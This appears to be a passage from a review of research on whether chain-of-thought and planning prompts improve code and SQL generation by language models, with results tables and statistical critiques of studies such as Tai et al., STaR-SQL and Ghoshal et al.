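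Models can make coding mistakes even when they follow a sound plan. Jin and colleagues gave smaller and larger models from the same family identical structured plans and examined the 174 cases in which only one of the two passed. The larger model passed in 117. Most of the failures (107) were errors with data types, list positions or edge cases. In 37 others, the reasoning was right but the code did not implement it. In one of these, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B chose an efficient method but called `math.gcd` without importing `math`, while the 7B model wrote a simpler program with the import and passed.

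Jin and colleagues also suspect that very large models overcomplicate simple problems, because Qwen3-Coder 30B beat the 480B version by nine cases to five on MBPP. Even if the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

#### Twelve programming languages

The multilingual test used HumanEval-XL, which translates the same problems into several languages. The paper gives 164 problems per language, but all its scores fit 80. The table shows averages over the 12 languages:

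| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-planning | Structured | DeepSeek-R1 chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 56.5% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 86.1% | 83.5% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| Average of six models | 71.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

Supplying plans again helped GPT-3.5 greatly but lowered GPT-5's scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The step-by-step instruction had almost no effect on average, which is further reason to doubt the larger loss on the Python benchmarks.

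Results for single languages are noisy because a score on 80 problems has a standard error of about 5 points. GPT-3.5 gained 18.8 points from self-planning in TypeScript and lost 1.3 in PHP. Some of the paper's summaries also don't match its tables. The paper reports an 18.5-point gain from self-planning in JavaScript, but the six models' scores give an average gain of 7.1.

Jin and colleagues conclude that plans help more in statically typed languages, such as Java and Go, where a compiler checks the type of each value before the program runs. Recalculated from the tables, the gain from self-planning was 6.8 points in these languages and 5.3 in dynamically typed ones such as Python and Ruby. This is a small difference to base a general rule on, and the explanation conflicts with the rest of the paper. Jin and colleagues argue that plans help on hard problems because the model starts out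 more uncertain about the code, but that plans help more in statically typed languages even though the model starts out less uncertain.

### Prompting models that already reason

GPT-5's gains may be small because it is a reasoning model and probably worked out a plan even under the direct prompt. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had already examined what a reasoning prompt can add to such a model, testing OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1-mini on HumanEval.

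| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain of thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without test results | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| LDB without test results | 91.5% | 94.4% |

Chain of thought made almost no difference to either model. OpenAI did not let users access o1-mini's chain of thought, so Wang and colleagues gave it one written by GPT-4o. The test therefore measured the effect of a weaker model's chain of thought, which is slightly different from asking o1-mini to reason more.

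The larger gains came from running the code. AgentCoder uses separate model roles to write programs and tests, and LDB shows the model the values of variables as its program runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the test results and the repeated repairs, AgentCoder scored lower than a direct prompt for both models. Test results can give the model information that is not in the prompt, unlike a chain of thought.

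Built-in reasoning helped most on problems that needed several steps. Wang and colleagues counted the steps in the summaries that ChatGPT displayed of o1-mini's reasoning. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 16.7% on problems with five or more steps and by 2.9% on those with fewer. On one problem about finding the smallest path through a grid, GPT-4o searched the possible paths exhaustively and ran out of time, while o1-mini found a faster algorithm.

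Scores above 94% on HumanEval leave little room for improvement, so these results can't rule out gains on harder tasks. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, June 2025) is a broader study that compared 14 prompting techniques on 10 software tasks. It scored code generation with CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to reference code, so its results don't show whether any prompt produced more working programs.

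Their classification tasks do have one right answer each. In defect detection, the model decides whether a function contains a flaw. Prompting the model to break the code into parts and examine each in turn raised average accuracy across four models from 66.2% to 73.7%. This was the best technique for the three models without built-in reasoning. For the fourth, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, assigning the model a role, such as code reviewer, worked best. On bug fixing, where the metric was again CodeBLEU, no technique beat the plain instruction for o3-mini.

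*Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) uses a planning prompt that tells the model to write its plan as comments at the top of the program, justify its choice of algorithm and list the edge cases. Another prompt asks for the plan in a separate response, with no code. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) still describes the evidence that chain of thought consistently improves code generation as inconclusive.

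### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of built-in reasoning by running Qwen3-32B on the same tasks five times with reasoning on and five times with it off. The bug-fixing tasks come from real Python projects, and the score on them is the share of bugs for which a single patch passes the tests.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Typical reasoning tokens |
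|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 |
| BugsInPy, bug fixing | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 |

The gain on MBPP Pro could easily be noise, since its 95% interval of −0.8 to 3.6 points includes zero. On HumanEval Pro the interval is 2.3 to 8.5 points, so a real benefit is likely, even though McNemar's test was significant in only two of the five runs. Both intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

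Huang and colleagues labelled each passage in 104 chains of thought from four reasoning models. In code generation, 43% of the passages were about choosing or developing an approach, 34% about checking it and 17% about interpreting the task. The models were already writing plans without being prompted to, which suggests why an extra planning prompt may be redundant. In bug fixing, the largest share, 46%, was about finding the cause of the failure.

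### Token costs

In Huang and colleagues' results on HumanEval Pro, reasoning solved 5.4 more problems per hundred and used a median of 3,318 reasoning tokens per problem, or roughly 61,000 for each additional problem solved. On MBPP Pro, the figure is nearly 160,000. Both estimates use the median in place of the mean, so they are probably too low, because a few chains are usually very long.

Longer reasoning chains did not reliably produce better programs. The four reasoning models scored between 76.0% and 77.1% on HumanEval Pro, although Qwen3's typical chain was about a third longer than the others. On MBPP Pro, two of the other models scored lower than Qwen3 did with its reasoning turned off, despite using about 1,450 and 1,740 tokens per task.

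Much of a chain may also be unnecessary. In one case, Qwen3 wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning that already contained the complete function before it gave a correct 12-line program. Huang and colleagues cut stored chains in half and had Qwen3, with reasoning off, write a program from what remained. None of the drops in score was statistically significant, though the largest was 3.1 points, on a benchmark of only 164 problems. The chains were cut after the models had finished them, so the experiment shows how much reasoning was enough but not how to tell when a model can stop.

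The model has to stop reasoning in time because a long chain of thought can use up the token limit before the model writes any code. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) studies this failure in explicit reasoning models.

In Jin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5-Mini's prompted plans took 200 to 700 tokens per problem and DeepSeek-R1's chains took 2,000 to 7,000, but the chains scored only 0.8 points higher than self-planning on the Python benchmarks. Jin and colleagues present this as 85–95% of the accuracy for a tenth of the tokens. That comparison overstates the plans' benefit, because direct prompting reaches 92% of the chains' accuracy with no plan. Self-planning achieved about 83% of the chains' gain over direct prompting, and the structured template achieved about 59%.

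Few-shot prompts also make every request longer because they include examples. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, self-planning used about 2,000 tokens per problem, while a direct prompt without examples used 172. Only 111 of the self-planning tokens were output. Using one example instead of eight cut the total to 625 tokens but lowered pass@1 from 60.3% to 53.2%.

Limiting the length of each reasoning step can also save tokens. Chain of Draft, a method first tested on mathematics, allows at most five words per step. Yang (2025), in *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, applied it to 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For one bug, the model's steps begin with "Find validation method" and "Check list condition logic", and it then writes the repair.

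| Prompt | Average output tokens | Average time | Quality, graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 277 | 5.0 s | 6.5 of 10 |
| Chain of thought | 1,188 | 17.6 s | 8.7 of 10 |
| Chain of Draft | 658 | 10.7 s | 8.2 of 10 |

Chain of Draft used 55% as many tokens as chain of thought, a far smaller saving than in the original work on mathematics, where it used 7.6% as many. This must be partly because the output includes the repair itself, which a limit on the reasoning steps does not shorten. Yang also tried drafts with fixed headings, several levels or a round of revision, and all used more tokens than the plain version.

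The study reliably measures how many tokens shorter steps save, but it can't show how many working repairs are lost as a result. Its quality scores are weak evidence because they cover only about 50 of the 300 problems and come from a language model that graded the repairs without running the projects' tests. Such a grader may score a repair higher because it comes with more explanation, or miss one that fails when it runs.

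## Studies that compare generated code with a reference text

Database queries and single lines of code are the main kinds of generated code that researchers still score by exact match. Both are short, so a correct answer has a reasonable chance of matching the reference. Several studies of queries have compared direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning, but there seems to be no such comparison for single lines.

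### Reasoning about a query clause by clause

In an early study of query generation, *Exploring Chain of Thought Style Prompting for Text-to-SQL*, Tai, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Codex on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and they repeated the tests with five random sets of examples.

One of their questions asks for the first name, last name and age of all female students. The reference query is `SELECT fname, lname, age FROM student WHERE sex = 'F'`. They compared direct prompting with four kinds of reasoning:

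- Chain of thought describes the query one clause at a time, in the order a database would process it. It takes the student table, keeps the rows where sex is F, and then selects the three columns.
- Least-to-most prompting breaks the question into simpler ones, here about all students and then about female students. The model writes a query for each in turn.
- Question decomposition lists the same simpler questions but writes only the final query, all in one response.
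- A variant of question decomposition also names the tables and columns that each simpler question needs.

The scores are test-suite accuracy, which compares the results of two queries on many databases:

| Prompt | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 86.8% | 65.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 63.2% |
| Chain of thought | 73.9% | 64.5% | 44.6% | 23.4% | 56.8% |
| Least-to-most | 88.1% | 68.7% | 52.9% | 39.5% | 66.0% |
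| Question decomposition | 89.8% | 71.3% | 53.1% | 38.6% | 67.4% |
| Question decomposition with column names | 89.6% | 74.1% | 52.4% | 38.1% | 68.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, while question decomposition with column names raised it by 5.2 points. On the extra-hard queries, chain of thought scored about a third lower than direct prompting.

Tai and colleagues blame error propagation, in which a mistake in the reasoning chain carries over into the query. A more detailed chain offers more chances for such a mistake. In one example, the task was to find the names and treatment dates of dogs of the rarest breed. Codex generated a plan that selected the name of the breed instead of the dogs' names and sorted the breeds with the most common first. It then generated a query that followed this plan.

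Least-to-most prompting can fail in a similar way. For a question about United Airlines flights to the city of Aberdeen, the first simpler question left out the city's name, and Codex wrote a query for an airport called "City". In the next query it changed only "City" to "Aberdeen", which was wrong because the flights table stores airport codes. Question decomposition avoids this problem because it has no intermediate queries to copy.

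Error propagation could plausibly explain the loss on extra-hard queries, but it is a weaker explanation for the easy ones, where chain of thought lost just as much (12.9 points, against 12.6 on the extra-hard queries). An easy query needs only a few steps, so errors have little chance to build up. The format of the chain may also have contributed. Tai and colleagues built their example chains from fixed templates, and the chain-of-thought score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across the five sets of examples, compared with 2.5 for direct prompting.

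They also compared the queries with the references clause by clause. They counted a clause as correct if it matched the reference or if the whole query passed the test suite, so a correct query in an unusual form was not marked down.

| Part of the query | Direct | Chain of thought | Question decomposition with column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 89.8% | 83.5% | 91.4% |
| WHERE | 66.1% | 70.7% | 72.4% |
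| GROUP BY | 74.7% | 67.1% | 76.6% |
| ORDER BY | 83.0% | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| Keywords | 84.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Chain of thought hurt sorting most but improved WHERE conditions by 4.6 points. The detailed steps therefore helped with part of the query, which the overall score doesn't show.

The benefit of question decomposition depended on the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, the version with column names scored 61.4%, slightly below direct prompting's 62.0%. With four, it beat direct prompting by 2.6 points. Results also varied by metric, with least-to-most prompting beating direct prompting by 2.8 points on test-suite accuracy but by only 0.2 points when the grader ran the queries on a single database.

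### Results under both metrics

More recent work on queries often trains the model to reason. In *STaR-SQL*, He, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each of 7,000 Spider training questions eight times, writing reasoning steps and a query each time. They kept the attempts with correct queries. Where the model failed, they showed it the reference query and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They then fine-tuned the model on the results and repeated the process.

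Their results include both exact set match, which ignores values here, and execution accuracy:

| Model and method | Execution accuracy | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot prompt | 55.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DIN-SQL prompts | 45.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4, few-shot prompt | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, DIN-SQL prompts | 74.2% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on queries only | 68.6% | 57.9% |
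| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with reasoning | 75.0% | 64.9% |
| The same, best of 16 chosen by a verifier | 86.6% | 72.5% |

DIN-SQL splits the task into finding the relevant columns, classifying the question, writing the query and correcting it. On both metrics, it helped GPT-4 but made the small Llama model worse.

Reasoning raised the fine-tuned model's scores by another 6.4 points in execution accuracy and 7.0 points in exact set match. The abstract of *STaR-SQL* reports a larger gain of 18.0 points over direct answers, but in that comparison the reasoning model had 16 attempts and a verifier, while the direct model had one attempt and no verifier.

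Exact set match also rewards a model for writing in the reference's style. Compared with the few-shot prompt, fine-tuning on queries alone raised execution accuracy by 13.6 points and exact set match by 23.7 points. The gain in exact set match was probably larger partly because the model learned the usual style of Spider's reference queries.

The two metrics can even move in opposite directions. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Text-to-SQL*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 alone and within COLA, a system with three model roles. One role narrows down the database, another splits up the question and writes a query with chain of thought, and the third runs the query and repairs it. These are the results on MultiSpider 1.0, a multilingual version of Spider:

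| Language | Execution accuracy, o1 alone | Execution accuracy, COLA | Exact match, o1 alone | Exact match, COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.7% | 95.0% | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| Chinese | 79.0% | 84.5% | 56.2% | 50.2% |
| Japanese | 79.9% | 83.5% | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Vietnamese | 78.0% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 42.2% |

With COLA, o1 returned correct results more often in Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese but matched the reference less often. Judged by exact match alone, COLA would appear to have made o1 worse. Exact match is stricter in this study than in *STaR-SQL* because it compares the standardised text of the whole query instead of sets of clauses.

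COLA also receives feedback from running its queries, so its gains don't measure the effect of chain of thought alone. On MultiSpider 2.0, a much harder benchmark with large business databases, Pham and colleagues added the roles one at a time. Execution accuracy rose from 5.6% to 15.4%, and the role that uses chain of thought accounted for 3.6 percentage points of the increase.

Some of the MultiSpider 2.0 scores are hard to reconcile. With DAIL-SQL, another prompting method, GPT-4o has 13.8% exact match in English but 12.3% execution accuracy. Two queries with the same text should return the same results, so exact match should not be higher than execution accuracy unless the standardisation removes something that affects the results, such as values.

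Benziane and Schepler's *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings* (2026) contains a more serious example of this problem. They tested 25 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Spider with six prompt formats, none of them chain-of-thought. With one format, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder had 39.9% exact set match and 0% execution accuracy. That would mean about 412 queries matched their references but none returned the right result.

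Wrong values could explain some of these failures, because exact set match ignores them, but many Spider questions involve no values. A fault in extracting or running the queries is more likely. For example, the script might have left extra text after a query, causing a database error without affecting the clause comparison.

The high scores in this study also look doubtful. A model with one billion parameters reached 97.2% execution accuracy when the system tried different prompts until a query ran without an error. That score is more than 10 points above He and colleagues' best result with a model eight times larger. The reported accuracy may partly reflect whether queries ran rather than whether they returned the right answer.

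### Queries with and without reasoning

Other recent studies compare reasoning with direct answers more closely but report only execution accuracy. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) recorded exact match during its experiments but left it out of the evaluation because different queries can answer the same question.

*ExCoT* (2025) reports that a simple chain-of-thought prompt alone brought no meaningful improvement for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-Coder or GPT-4o.

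Training on reasoning has worked better. *Think2SQL* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned with and without reasoning text:

| Model | Simple | Medium | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, without reasoning | 51.0% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 42.7% |
| 3B, with reasoning | 53.1% | 36.6% | 30.1% | 46.0% |
| 7B, without reasoning | 53.7% | 31.0% | 27.3% | 44.3% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 57.3% | 40.0% | 29.4% | 49.4% |

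The paper concludes that reasoning helps most with challenging questions and small models. In this comparison, the 3B model did gain most on the challenging questions (7.7 points), but the 7B model gained most on the medium ones and gained more overall (5.1 points against the 3B model's 3.3).

Sampling several answers may also help more when the model reasons. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), a model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning scored 83.8% on Spider with one answer and 84.2% with a majority vote over eight. A version that always reasoned reached 87.1% with the same vote. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning producing more varied answers.

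Chaturvedi and colleagues had their system write a step-by-step plan before each query. On 100 Spider questions, removing the plan lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and from 89% to 88% with GPT-5. Even if removing the plan changed only five of Claude's answers, all from correct to incorrect, an exact McNemar's test would give p ≈ 0.06. The system also compares each result with the reference answer to decide whether to try again. Real users have no reference answer, so the system should be expected to score lower in practice.

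### Completing a single line

In line completion, the model receives unfinished code and writes the next or missing line. Exact match is more informative here than for a whole function because a single statement has fewer equivalent forms and must fit the names and structure of the code around it.

The number of repeated answers gives a rough idea of the difference. In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per task from a small code model. For whole functions, all ten answers differed in 96% of tasks. For single lines and function calls, at least eight of the ten answers were the same in 24% to 35% of tasks.

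Exact match still rejects some correct lines. If the reference is `total = sum(xs)`, a model gets no credit for writing `total = 0` followed by a loop. It also gets no credit for writing `return 4 * v0` if the reference has `return v0 * 4`.

Researchers often choose a metric based on the length of the answer. *SelfRACG* (2025) reports exact match and edit similarity, which is higher when fewer characters need to be changed, and adds pass@1 only for whole functions. *Seed-Coder* (2025) tests base models by having them fill a gap in code, given the text before and after it. It allows only 50 tokens for single lines, which leaves little room for a chain of thought.

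No published study appears to test the same model on the same lines of code with and without a chain-of-thought prompt and report exact match. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It presents IntentCoder, which writes a note about what the developer is trying to do, averaging 20 tokens, and then writes the line. IntentCoder's training rewards similarity to the reference line, use of the same identifiers, the required format, and an answer of exactly one line.

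Dai and colleagues tested it on 3,000 completions each in Java and Python from RepoBench, a benchmark built from real projects. These are the exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.8% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| IntentCoder | 42.5% | 35.9% |

Compared with the untrained model, IntentCoder also raised edit similarity from 62.8% to 77.5% in Java and from 52.4% to 71.6% in Python. But the rewards and training method changed along with the written reasoning, so these scores don't isolate the reasoning's effect.

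### Extra computation without written reasoning

CARET also spends more computation on each line, but it writes no reasoning. It samples ten candidate lines and returns the most common one if at least 80% agree. If the most common line has less than 20% of the samples, it draws ten more with different code retrieved from the project. In the remaining cases it scores each distinct candidate as

0.75 · r + 0.25 · v

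Here r reflects the probability that a small model assigns to the code after the gap when the candidate fills it, and v is the candidate's share of the samples. CARET rescales both to between 0 and 1. In one example, the most common candidate was `get_by_id(1)`, but the code after the gap used `order1.id`, so CARET chose the correct line, `get_by_id(order1.id)`.

Wang and colleagues tested CARET on three benchmarks with six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. It raised exact match by an average of 10.8 points over a single greedy answer and 5.3 points over a majority vote of ten. The first figure overstates the gain because the greedy baseline used a prompt that combined two kinds of retrieved code and often did badly. Against the best single-answer method for each model and benchmark, the average gain was about 6.3 points. CARET needed about 1.45 times the computation of one answer and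 took 1.3 to 2.9 times as long.

Much of the gain came from the code after the gap, which the prompts left out. Without that code, the smallest DeepSeek Coder's score on one line-level benchmark fell from 41.8% to 34.9%, below the 36.1% of an ordinary majority vote. The results therefore don't show that a chain of thought written from the prompt alone would help. The method also didn't work on whole functions, where the samples almost never agreed.

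### Inferring the intent first

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Context to Intent*, tested written reasoning on whole functions that lack a docstring, the short description at the top of a function. They report pass@1, edit similarity and CodeBLEU, but not exact match. Their method reasons from the names and the preceding code, writes a docstring, and then writes the function. The pass@1 scores below are for 1,211 Python functions:

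| Model | Direct | Prompted to write a docstring first | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 17.5% | 17.6% | 26.3% |
| Code Llama 13B | 19.0% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 21.3% | 21.0% | 29.5% |

Asking for a docstring made almost no difference, but training on about 40,000 examples of reasoning added 8 to 9 points. Most of this gain came from the reasoning steps. When Li and colleagues trained Code Llama 7B on the same functions and docstrings without those steps, it reached only 19.7%.

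Stronger models improved with only two worked examples of the reasoning in the prompt. Pass@1 rose from 29.6% to 33.8% for GPT-4o and from 30.9% to 33.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and edit similarity rose by 1.7 and 2.7 points, respectively. On a second benchmark, however, asking the three smaller models to write a docstring before the code lowered edit similarity by 1 to 3 points.

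## Tests of why gains differ between models

Two models that respond differently to the same reasoning prompt usually differ in size, training data and answer length, so their scores alone cannot show which difference is responsible. A few studies have changed one factor while holding most others fixed. Others have looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning. All scores below are pass@1 unless noted.

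### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak et al., 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It tested them on each problem with and without the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" above it. The models used greedy decoding and could generate at most 512 tokens.

| Model | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, with prefix | Change | Change on MBPP | Change on LiveCodeBench |
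|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, base | 17.7% | 34.1% | +16.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, base | 15.9% | 44.5% | +28.7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 | – | – |
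| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 | −2.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Code Llama 7B, base | 31.1% | 24.4% | −6.7 | – | – |

On HumanEval's 164 problems, the prefix raised the smallest Qwen base model from 16 correct answers to 38 and lowered its instruction-tuned version from 106 to 81. McNemar's test gave p < 0.001 for both changes. The larger instruction-tuned models changed little, with the 7B version solving one problem fewer and the 14B version four more. DeepSeek-Coder showed no significant change on any benchmark.

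The smaller effects are less certain because Ghoshal and colleagues made 16 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 16 gives about 0.003, and only the four HumanEval changes of more than 13 points have p-values below that. The changes on MBPP and LiveCodeBench do not, and neither does Code Llama's loss (p = 0.022).

According to a footnote, Code Llama answered only 50 problems, but its reported scores are not multiples of 2%, as they would then have to be. They match 51 and 40 correct answers out of 164. The DeepSeek base model scored 29.8% on all of MBPP without the prefix, but only 2.0% on the half that the researchers set aside for a later test. That implies a score of 57.6% on the other half, although no other model's scores on the two halves differ by more than 5 points. Because the base model's scores are hard to reconcile, the evidence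 that DeepSeek-Coder is insensitive to the prefix comes mainly from the instruction-tuned version.

Larger models can still lose accuracy with some reasoning prompts. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 28.7 points on the same benchmark, with a different prompt and different token limits.

The Qwen comparison varied both instruction tuning and input format, although Ghoshal and colleagues describe instruction tuning as the only variable. The instruction-tuned models received each problem in their usual chat format, and the base models received it as plain text.

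### Did the base models reason at all?

The base models' direct scores are suspiciously low. Without the prefix, the 14B base model scored slightly lower than the 7B base model, while the instruction-tuned 14B model scored 84.1%. The 14B base model probably failed most problems because of how it wrote its answers rather than because it lacked coding knowledge. Nearly half of the 1.5B base model's direct answers reached the token limit without a complete block of code.

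The prefix also shortened that model's answers from an average of 317 tokens to 253, though a chain of thought should make them longer. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that a base model treats the comment as documentation, which focuses the model on finishing the program. If so, little of the 13.4-point gain came from reasoning.

Their tests of other prefixes point the same way. They tried 11 comments in all, and the table shows some of the results for the two 1.5B Qwen models on half of HumanEval, or 82 problems:

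| Comment above the problem | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 47.6% |
| Think step by step before implementing | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| Plan your solution before coding | 11.0% | 48.8% |
| Break this problem into sub-problems | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| As an expert Python programmer | 8.5% | 56.1% |
| Use type hints throughout | 22.0% | 53.7% |

All 11 comments raised the base model's score, and the largest gain came from the request for type hints, which doesn't call for reasoning. The request to plan did not lower the instruction-tuned model's score, though it is nearly the same instruction as the request to think step by step. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of up to 5.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little. But the instruction-tuned model's large loss seems to come from the wording of the step-by-step request more than from reasoning prompts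 in general.

The instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder evidently ignored the prefix, which lengthened its answers by an average of only two tokens. Its steady score is therefore not evidence of whether written reasoning would help it. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's instruction-tuning data contained mostly bare code and Qwen's contained more explanation, but they had no access to either company's data.

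### Answers that run out of room

A prompt that makes a model write more also makes it more likely to reach the token limit before it finishes the program. Ghoshal and colleagues tested this explanation by recording the length of every HumanEval answer. They counted an answer as cut off if it reached 512 tokens without a complete block of code.

| | Qwen 1.5B, base | Qwen 1.5B, instruction-tuned | DeepSeek 1.3B, instruction-tuned |
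|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, direct | 317 | 227 | 169 |
| Average tokens, with prefix | 253 | 339 | 171 |
| Cut off, direct | 48.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Cut off, with prefix | 38.4% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Correct among answers that fitted, direct | 19% | 66.7% | 68% |
| Correct among answers that fitted, with prefix | 34% | 52.3% | 65% |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the prefix raised the number of cut-off answers from 2 to 15, and none of them passed. If the extra problems were as easy as the rest, truncation lowered the model's score by 7.9% × 0.667, or about 5 points, which is roughly a third of the loss.

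The estimate is approximate because the rates in the table imply overall scores of 65.9% and 47.5%, not the 64.6% and 49.4% in the main results, and because the problems that led to very long answers may have been harder than average. But truncation cannot explain the whole drop. Even if all 15 cut-off answers had passed, the model would still have solved 10 fewer problems than with the direct prompt.

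The rest of the loss came from answers that fitted within the limit, where the share of correct programs fell by 14.4 points. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that explanatory text competes with the code. But they did not examine the failed programs, and a script that sometimes failed to extract the code from longer answers would produce the same drop. Rerunning the test with a higher limit and reading the failures would help separate these causes.

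Truncation is also consistent with the loss disappearing in larger models. Of the 14B model's answers that reached the length limit, 71.7% already contained a complete block of code.

### Forcing a model to stop reasoning

Reasoning models can reach even a generous token limit before they finish reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* counts each such case as an overflow, and tests seven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The six test sets cover simple functions, programs that use libraries, contest problems (two sets), and CRUXEval's input prediction and output prediction tasks.

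Overflow was rare on simple functions for most models, though NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B overflowed on 27.7% of them. On the contest problems, several models overflowed often, and some did so in more than half of their answers on at least one benchmark. Within the Qwen3 family, overflow became much less common as model size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

A higher token limit would rarely have helped, because 94% of the chains that exceeded the limit were repeating the same text in a loop. Of the chains that passed 16,000 tokens and still led to an answer, 99% contained no loop. In the previous experiment, however, the small Qwen model hit a limit of only 512 tokens, and some of its answers might have succeeded with a few hundred more.

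To test overflow as a cause, the researchers limited each model's reasoning to a set number of tokens, then inserted the marker that ends the reasoning to force an answer. They tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens. With a moderate limit, NVIDIA's code-specialised OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-7B gained almost 20 points on average over the six test sets. The model, the task and the reasoning up to the limit were unchanged, so this is strong evidence that failing to stop had caused much of the model's low score. The researchers chose the best limit after seeing the results, so the estimated gain is somewhat optimistic.

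Qwen3-8B, Ai2's Olmo 3 7B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output also improved with a suitable stopping point. The larger Qwen3 models matched or slightly exceeded their usual scores because they had little overflow to begin with. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B did best, on average, when it had to answer immediately, so failing to stop in time was not its only problem.

Asking for shorter reasoning worked less well than enforcing it. One prompt replaced step-by-step reasoning with a few points to consider, such as inputs and edge cases. It cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow from 21.4% to 3.6%, but accuracy stayed about the same, perhaps because the model could not solve most of those problems anyway. The same prompt and a plain request for brevity lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, though that model rarely overflowed. A request to use at most 8,000 tokens had little effect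 on the length of most models' reasoning.

Switching reasoning off completely affects models differently. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher with reasoning than without it on LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher on CodeContests, while Olmo 3 7B did as well or better without reasoning on several test sets. On CRUXEval, reasoning raised the three Qwen3 models' scores by an average of 34 points but often lowered the NVIDIA models' scores.

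### Recognising the prompt

Ghoshal and colleagues also looked for an explanation in their models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a transformer computes from a text. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from one layer's activations whether the prompt included the step-by-step comment.

In all four small models, the probe was more than 90% accurate by the first layer and reached 100% within the first 10–15% of the layers. This held whether the comment raised, lowered or did not change the model's score. A failure to register the comment therefore does not explain why the models respond to it differently.

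This finding is modest because the two prompts contain different words, which a probe should be able to detect. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but not how the model uses it. Testing whether these activations cause the gain or loss would require altering them and checking whether the answers change.

A second classifier used activations from the third layer to choose one of the 11 comments, or none, for each problem. On half of HumanEval, the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model scored 53.7% with this method, compared with 34.1% with the step-by-step comment on every problem (p = 0.012). However, it scored 56.1% with the "expert Python programmer" comment on every problem. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, the method was not significantly better than the step-by-step comment.

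### Learning to reason before or after the code

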